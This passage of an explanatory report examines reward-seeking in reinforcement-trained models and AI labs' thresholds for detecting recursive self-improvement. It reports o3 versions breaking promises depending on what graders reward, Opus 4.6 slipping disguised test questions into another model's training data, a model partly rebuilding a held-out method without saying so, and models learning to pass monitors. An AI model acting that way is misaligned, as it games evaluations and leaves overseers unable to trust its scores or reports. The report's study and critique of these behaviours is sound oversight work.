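The researchers put the information in documents because a model that reads it in a prompt might infer that it is being tested. They applied the method to two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in the same reinforcement learning run.

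| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues call this sensitivity to the grader "reward-seeking". It also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though unevenly. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the model's behaviour changed much less over the run, so a greater tendency to believe documents doesn't fully explain the late version's behaviour. In a separate experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 points on average, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

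These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product OpenAI released. People disagree about whether safety training removes the tendency. In a forum discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant says the main question is how much later training undoes o3's reasoning about reward and how much it only masks it, and believes the reasoning is "definitely not completely undone".

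The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking. Which tasks a model trains on may matter more. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a smaller Olmo model learned to cheat on its training tasks and then also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

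More varied training tasks may even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

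Developers usually add variety to training tasks to stop models from relying on narrow tricks. That may well work, but it also gives a broader strategy, working out what the grader will reward, an advantage over those tricks. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can help in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, it can help in only 10. Working out what the grader will reward can help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

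### When the model trains its successor

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after receiving a rather vague prompt. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this.

An agent with such a job may choose the training data, write the practice tasks and build the program that grades them. If it is a reward-seeker, it will put its effort into whatever it expects people to check. In a small example from PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 slipped disguised test questions into another model's training data, which would have raised that model's score without a matching gain in ability. A laboratory that trusted the score might then let the new model train the next one.

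Ordinary safety tests may not reveal the problem, because a reward-seeker has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks it is being graded. Training it on the behaviour it gets wrong may only teach it what graders want in that situation. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a reward-seeking model passes the tendency on to models it trains. It could do so unintentionally. If it wrote a grader that had its own blind spots, training with that grader could teach the successor to exploit them.

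### What the remedies cost

Hidden tests work only while agents can't find the answers. PostTrainBench used public benchmarks, so an agent with internet access could download the questions. Epoch avoided this by cutting off the internet and choosing a method, SDPO, that its models had not seen. But before Epoch finished writing up the results, companies released newer models that had apparently learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Labs that rely on hidden tests therefore need a steady supply of unpublished questions, which outsiders can't inspect while they are in use.

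Using several measures makes it harder for an agent to score well by improving only one skill, but averaging them still rewards it for concentrating on the easiest one. In PostTrainBench, function calling makes up about 7% of the overall score's weight but accounted for about 35% of Opus 4.6's gain over the untrained models. A laboratory could instead require a minimum score on every test, but that would take more testing and rule out some worthwhile trades, such as a large gain in coding for a small loss in poetry. It would also be little help against a reward-seeker, which can study several graders just as it can study one.

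Repeating an experiment at larger scale can expose lucky results and methods that work only in small models, but it is expensive. OpenRSI, a project that is building large tests for research agents, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 H100 hours per run and a post-training task that takes 20,864. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume, one run costs between $46,000 and $63,000, compared with up to $30 for the chip in a PostTrainBench run. Even in the RSI Tax study, which was far smaller in scale, testing used most of the improvement tokens. A laboratory could afford large replications for a few finalists but not for every attempt in training. A larger run also doesn't help if the training data contain the test questions. For results like Fable 5's, it is cheaper to rerun both the new method and the old one several times and count every run.

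Human experts can judge whether a question was worth asking and whether the evidence answers it. The main drawback is the time they need. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each needed specialists and days of review. If training an agent took 10,000 graded papers and each took an expert two days, the grading would take about 87 working years. Expert verdicts are also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn the reviewers' tastes along with their standards. And if people have to check every result, as Epoch did, the agent saves them much less work.

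A laboratory can also keep some measures for monitoring and never train on them. The contrastive test for reward-seeking would suit this purpose, as would random audits of training data. Each use of the contrastive test requires training extra copies of the model and sampling their behaviour hundreds of times, but keeping a monitor out of training is harder than running it. When a monitor detects a problem, the quickest fix is to train the model until the monitor no longer detects it, but then a good reading may only mean that the model has learned to pass the monitor's checks. Developers have to look for the cause instead, such as a practice task that rewards cheating, and may have to delay a release while they do. If they choose the version with the best reading, they are also using the monitor for selection. This applies much weaker pressure than training does, but the pressure grows with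 the number of versions they compare.

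## Which quantities do laboratories use as warning thresholds?

AI companies watch for dangerous self-improvement mainly by measuring how much of their researchers' work AI can do and how fast AI progresses. Anthropic's threshold for the second measure is a doubling of that pace. In 2026 the company's progress reached roughly that level, but Anthropic and outside experts disagreed on whether it had crossed the threshold, partly because of redacted data and the way Anthropic defined the doubling.

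### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions they call for. The table compares their thresholds for AI research.

| Company | AI does researchers' work | AI progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Capabilities improve at twice the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of AI |
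| OpenAI, lower level | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | – |
| OpenAI, upper level | An AI agent is better at research than human scientists | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past |

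Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's definitions come from the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, which has since reached version 3.1. Meeting either test is enough to reach the threshold at Anthropic and at OpenAI's upper level. Google DeepMind treats its two tests as separate levels.

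If Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work would meet the company's first test even if they cost $5 billion a year. This allowance makes the warning come earlier, which is sensible because the cost of running a given model tends to fall. But the models must be able to replace every researcher. If AI did 95% of the work and people spent all their time on the other 5%, the laboratory could do up to 20 times as much research without meeting the test.

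OpenAI's lower level is a form of researcher uplift, but it is hard to say how much work an assistant adds. The survey in which OpenAI's researchers would give up 40% of their team to keep frontier AI offers a rough guide. If 60 people with frontier AI do as much as 100 with the older GPT-5.2, the newer AI adds the equivalent of two-thirds of a person to each of the 60. That is close to one assistant each, before counting what GPT-5.2 adds over OpenAI's 2024 baseline. The survey answers are opinions, though, not measurements of output.

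Critics object more to the upper level. The proposal to halt AI development at a two-month time horizon came from the view that OpenAI's threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. The first complaint is right about pace. A fifth of the usual time means five times the usual pace, while METR considered even a factor of 3 at Anthropic only a possibility. If the faster pace must last four months before it counts, OpenAI will have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate by then.

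Anyone can measure the pace in OpenAI's fivefold threshold by counting the weeks between two models, but it is hard to decide what counts as a generation. OpenAI's example is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, but a company can release several small upgrades instead of one large one. A fixed gain on a capability index would be easier to check. In OpenAI's defence, it describes the fivefold pace as a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. OpenAI has also committed to halt further development if this level is crossed, until it has specified adequate safeguards, and a company will naturally set a higher bar for a halt than for extra reporting.

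Google DeepMind's test for pace has no numerical threshold. This avoids disputes over whether a measurement of 1.97 falls short of a threshold of 2, but it leaves the company to decide what "substantially" means. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, and estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report reaching one by late 2027.

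### How Anthropic's threshold changed

| Date | What Anthropic's threshold measured |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help |
| October 2024 | Replacing an entry-level researcher, or a dramatic speed-up in the growth of effective compute |
| March 2025 | The same two quantities, as separate levels |
| April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or improving capabilities at twice the rate expected without AI's help |
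| July 2026 | The same, but the pace must also be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has observed without much help from AI |

In 2024, Anthropic changed its threshold from a model's ability to survive and copy itself to its ability to do AI research. Anthropic had decided that the self-copying it first considered did not require stronger safeguards, and kept it only as a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It added AI research because rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks.

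Moving from one junior researcher to the whole staff made the threshold much harder to reach. The old test gave a wide safety margin, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff. Its practical weakness was that Anthropic's tests of entry-level research work were mostly saturated by early 2026.

The test for pace also changed units. In 2024 Anthropic measured effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and set the threshold at two years of such growth within one year, or roughly 1,000-fold. The current policy refers to capabilities in general. Its example of a normal year is one in which effective compute grows 9-fold, and 1,000-fold growth would be about three times that pace (log 1,000 / log 9 = 3.1). A "doubling" can therefore require very different amounts of progress, depending on which years are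 treated as normal.

The change in July is the most debatable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the April version, compared the pace of progress only with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress on some index used to run at 15 points a year and would by now have slowed to 10 without AI, but AI keeps it at 20. That pace crosses the April threshold because it is twice 10, but it falls short of the July threshold of 30, which is twice the earlier pace.

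Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the two effects may keep cancelling out, and there is less reason to expect acceleration. The earlier pace of progress also has the advantage as a baseline that it was observed, which is impossible for the pace there would have been without AI.

This reasoning is sound for predicting runaway growth, but weaker for oversight. In the example, half of the laboratory's progress already depends on AI. If a large new supply of chips, for example, ended the slowdown, the pace could jump with little warning. Anthropic also tightened another condition in July, so that the trend must now seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, rather than merely be one that "could".

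### A survey of 16 people

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first real test of the research threshold in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher, so the risk from automated research was very low. Most of the company's own tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several ways such a survey could miss a warning.

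The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so the answers would have looked the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR objected to the wording and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk can still bias the result. The survey also introduced its main table as a list of capabilities "that we don't expect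 to see", which is a poor way to ask for an independent opinion.

Even a perfect survey would have missed part of the danger. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing every researcher, by running all the experiments while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic's policy had included acceleration as a test since 2024, but the February report's argument depended on ruling out full automation.

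METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable, but its method might have given the same answer if the risk had been much higher.

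METR suggested inexpensive improvements to the survey, including more respondents, neutral wording, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or a free choice of percentage. METR also asked for earlier signs of acceleration, such as growth in algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs.

In June, METR (2026) tested the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Replacing Anthropic's entire staff therefore still seemed some way off, and attention shifted to the pace of progress.

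### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from automated research as low and placed the company below its threshold. The public version, as quoted by Brinsa, said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating. The forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the report's capability data showed faster-than-linear growth, though less than the doubling in the policy.

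In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If an estimate of 1.97 is equally likely to be too high or too low, there is nearly an even chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high, which lowers that chance but doesn't make it small. "Less than two" was a fair summary of the company's best guess but didn't convey the uncertainty, which matters more when deciding whether to take precautions.

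In its review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, METR concluded that the catastrophic risk was low but that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible, because a warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. They would be a problem only if Anthropic used the low risk as evidence that its models had not crossed the threshold.

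The same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra found the statement in the company's S-1, the document American companies file before first selling shares to the public. A company has reason to be more cautious in such a filing, since investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk. Anthropic's policy applies to a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so if it expected one soon, it had already met that part of the test. But "may" is weaker than "expect", so the filing doesn't settle whether it had.

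### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold. On this view, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. METR's assessment seems to meet both conditions, since it puts progress at about twice the earlier rate and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

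On a stricter reading of the July policy, doubling the earlier pace is not enough, because the policy also requires twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Progress without AI would be 1.2 times its earlier pace on the simplest reading of METR's figures, so the actual pace would have to reach 2.4 times. The April version contained the same comparison, so the July change did not cause this result. METR's central figures therefore give little support to the suspicion that Anthropic escaped its threshold by rewriting it a week before the date of the models in its report.

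Whether Anthropic is over the threshold depends on where the pace of progress falls within the range that METR considers unsurprising. Suppose progress is now 3 times as fast as before and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.4 times as fast as before, so the threshold would be twice that, or 2.8, and Anthropic would be over it. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, Anthropic is far below the threshold however it is interpreted.

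The policy is also inconsistent about how much AI has to contribute. Another condition requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automated research, which suggests that AI need not have caused all of it. But if the pace is double what it would be without AI, AI has by definition caused the whole doubling. Anthropic may mean "the rate we'd expect" more loosely, as a forecast from past trends. If so, stating how to calculate it would remove much of the disagreement.

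The choice of baseline also affects whether a laboratory crosses the threshold. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires the fastest extended rate, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose a laboratory averaged 15 points a year but managed 18 during its best three generations. Doubling these rates gives a threshold of 30 by METR's method and 36 by the policy's, so a pace of 33 would cross only METR's. The three-generation rule is sensible because it stops one unusually good model from setting the threshold too high. The policy sets no such minimum for the recent pace, so a single jump could still trigger the warning by mistake.

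The definition is also unclear about whose progress counts. Anthropic refers to the pace of "AI progress", which could mean progress in its own models or across the whole industry. METR's estimate was 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 with other developers included. If the aim is to detect a feedback loop inside the company, it should count its own models. But then the company could trigger the warning by catching up with OpenAI, which nostalgebraist suspects happened.

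### The November pause

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued.

The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This acts directly on the feedback loop. If a new model normally appears every four months and immediately starts helping with the next one, the wait makes each cycle about 12% longer. The effect would be smaller if researchers could make good use of the old model in the meantime.

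The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecast comes from a model and doesn't count what Anthropic may learn about security and alignment during the six weeks. It still suggests that delaying one large training run does little to slow dangerous capabilities when the rest of the research continues.

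Anthropic's policy would not automatically have required this pause, even if the company had declared the threshold crossed.

### What follows from crossing

Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable". Anthropic plans to have several precautions in place by then. It wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published aims. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and reviews by at least one independent expert.

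The policy sets a higher standard for the industry. A developer should be able to argue strongly that its models have no dangerous goals and that not even a hostile government could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone.

Anthropic promises to delay development mainly in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in what seems the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing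 in other situations.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could end up in front. This is a serious argument, and OpenAI's commitment to halt is not clearly better, since it takes effect at a much higher level. But Anthropic's threshold therefore mostly triggers precautions and disclosure, and someone who hears that the company has a "threshold for dramatic acceleration" could easily expect more than that.

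In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to revise thresholds they cross without harm, but wants them to honour the ones they set. Some revision is reasonable. Anthropic's first threshold, for self-copying, would probably have led to costly safeguards for models that did not need them. But a company may learn to treat every crossing as proof that the threshold was too low. A rule that changes apply only to later models would reduce this temptation, though it would also keep a bad threshold in force for a few months.

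### Who decides?

Anthropic itself determines whether the threshold has been met. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has important redactions, and the company decides whether a model is highly capable. The policy therefore does not guarantee an outside check if Anthropic wrongly believes that it is below the threshold, which is when a check would be most useful. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can ask for a review at any time.

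Anthropic has done more than it was required to. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, on varying terms. The table compares three of these reviews.

| Published | Subject | What METR relied on from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
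| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report, and the pace of progress | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the October review relatively lightweight. The November review was far deeper and the only one of the three with major redactions. METR could at least say publicly that Anthropic had used its right to redact. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts that the report would not have been available without them. He suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the redacted text.

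Under the policy's rules for a full review, the outside experts would receive nearly everything and would have to comment on whether the redactions were justified. They could not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the policy gives the company no veto over their conclusions. But they could not publish confidential details, so readers would depend on their judgement.

Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August report's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude's approval is a useful extra check on the reasoning, since an AI can read a long report quickly and may catch errors, but it is not an independent check. Anthropic warns that once a model crosses the research threshold, AI may have produced much of the evidence about its own safety, and developers will have to consider whether it manipulated that evidence.

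### Early signs and the burden of proof

A measured doubling in the pace of progress is a late sign, because it takes time to distinguish a faster pace from one model scoring well by chance. If progress normally runs at 15 points a year and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, the gain between two models has a standard error of 2.8 points. At double the pace, the extra gain takes about four and a half months to reach twice that error, and by then the laboratory has made about nine months of normal progress. This calculation assumes that everyone agrees on the baseline.

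Inputs to research can change sooner. Examples are the compute a company spends on running research agents, the share of projects that AI leads, and the growth in algorithmic efficiency that METR recommended tracking. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Such a trend gives more notice than a capability index, but it can cause false alarms. AI could lead most projects without speeding up progress much if people still led the important ones or if experiments had to wait for chips.

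Waiting for proof that AI caused the acceleration would delay the warning further. Anthropic asks only that AI's role be plausible, which is a sensible compromise. Without this condition, a company might trigger a warning about self-improvement just by buying many more chips. The cause matters less for oversight, though, because safety staff have just as little time to test a model if extra chips have doubled the pace.

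How a company handles uncertainty can matter as much as the threshold it chooses. Suppose the threshold is twice the normal pace of progress, the measured pace rises by 0.1 times the normal pace each month, and every estimate could be off by 0.6 either way. If the company acts as soon as it can't rule out that the threshold has been reached, it acts when the estimate is 1.4. If it waits until it is confident, it acts at 2.6, a year later. Progress runs at about twice the normal pace during that year, so the company acts after roughly two more years' worth of normal progress.

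In 2024, Anthropic took on this burden by requiring itself to show that its models were far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks. An estimate of 1.97 could hardly have satisfied that standard. Under the current wording, the threshold counts as met only once Anthropic determines that it is, so uncertainty favours the company.

The timing of assessments raises a similar problem. The 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of other improvements. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it quadruples in about seven and a half months, and if that pace doubles, it quadruples in half the time. Assessments tied to effective compute therefore become more frequent as research speeds up. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, however fast its models improve. It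 partly compensates by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater research risks than those it has already analysed in public.

Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences. For example, a measured pace of 1.5 could trigger an outside review, and a real possibility of 2 could trigger the full precautions. A company would lose less by admitting that it had crossed the lower threshold, and the reviewers could settle the baseline before anyone had to argue over small differences in the measured pace.
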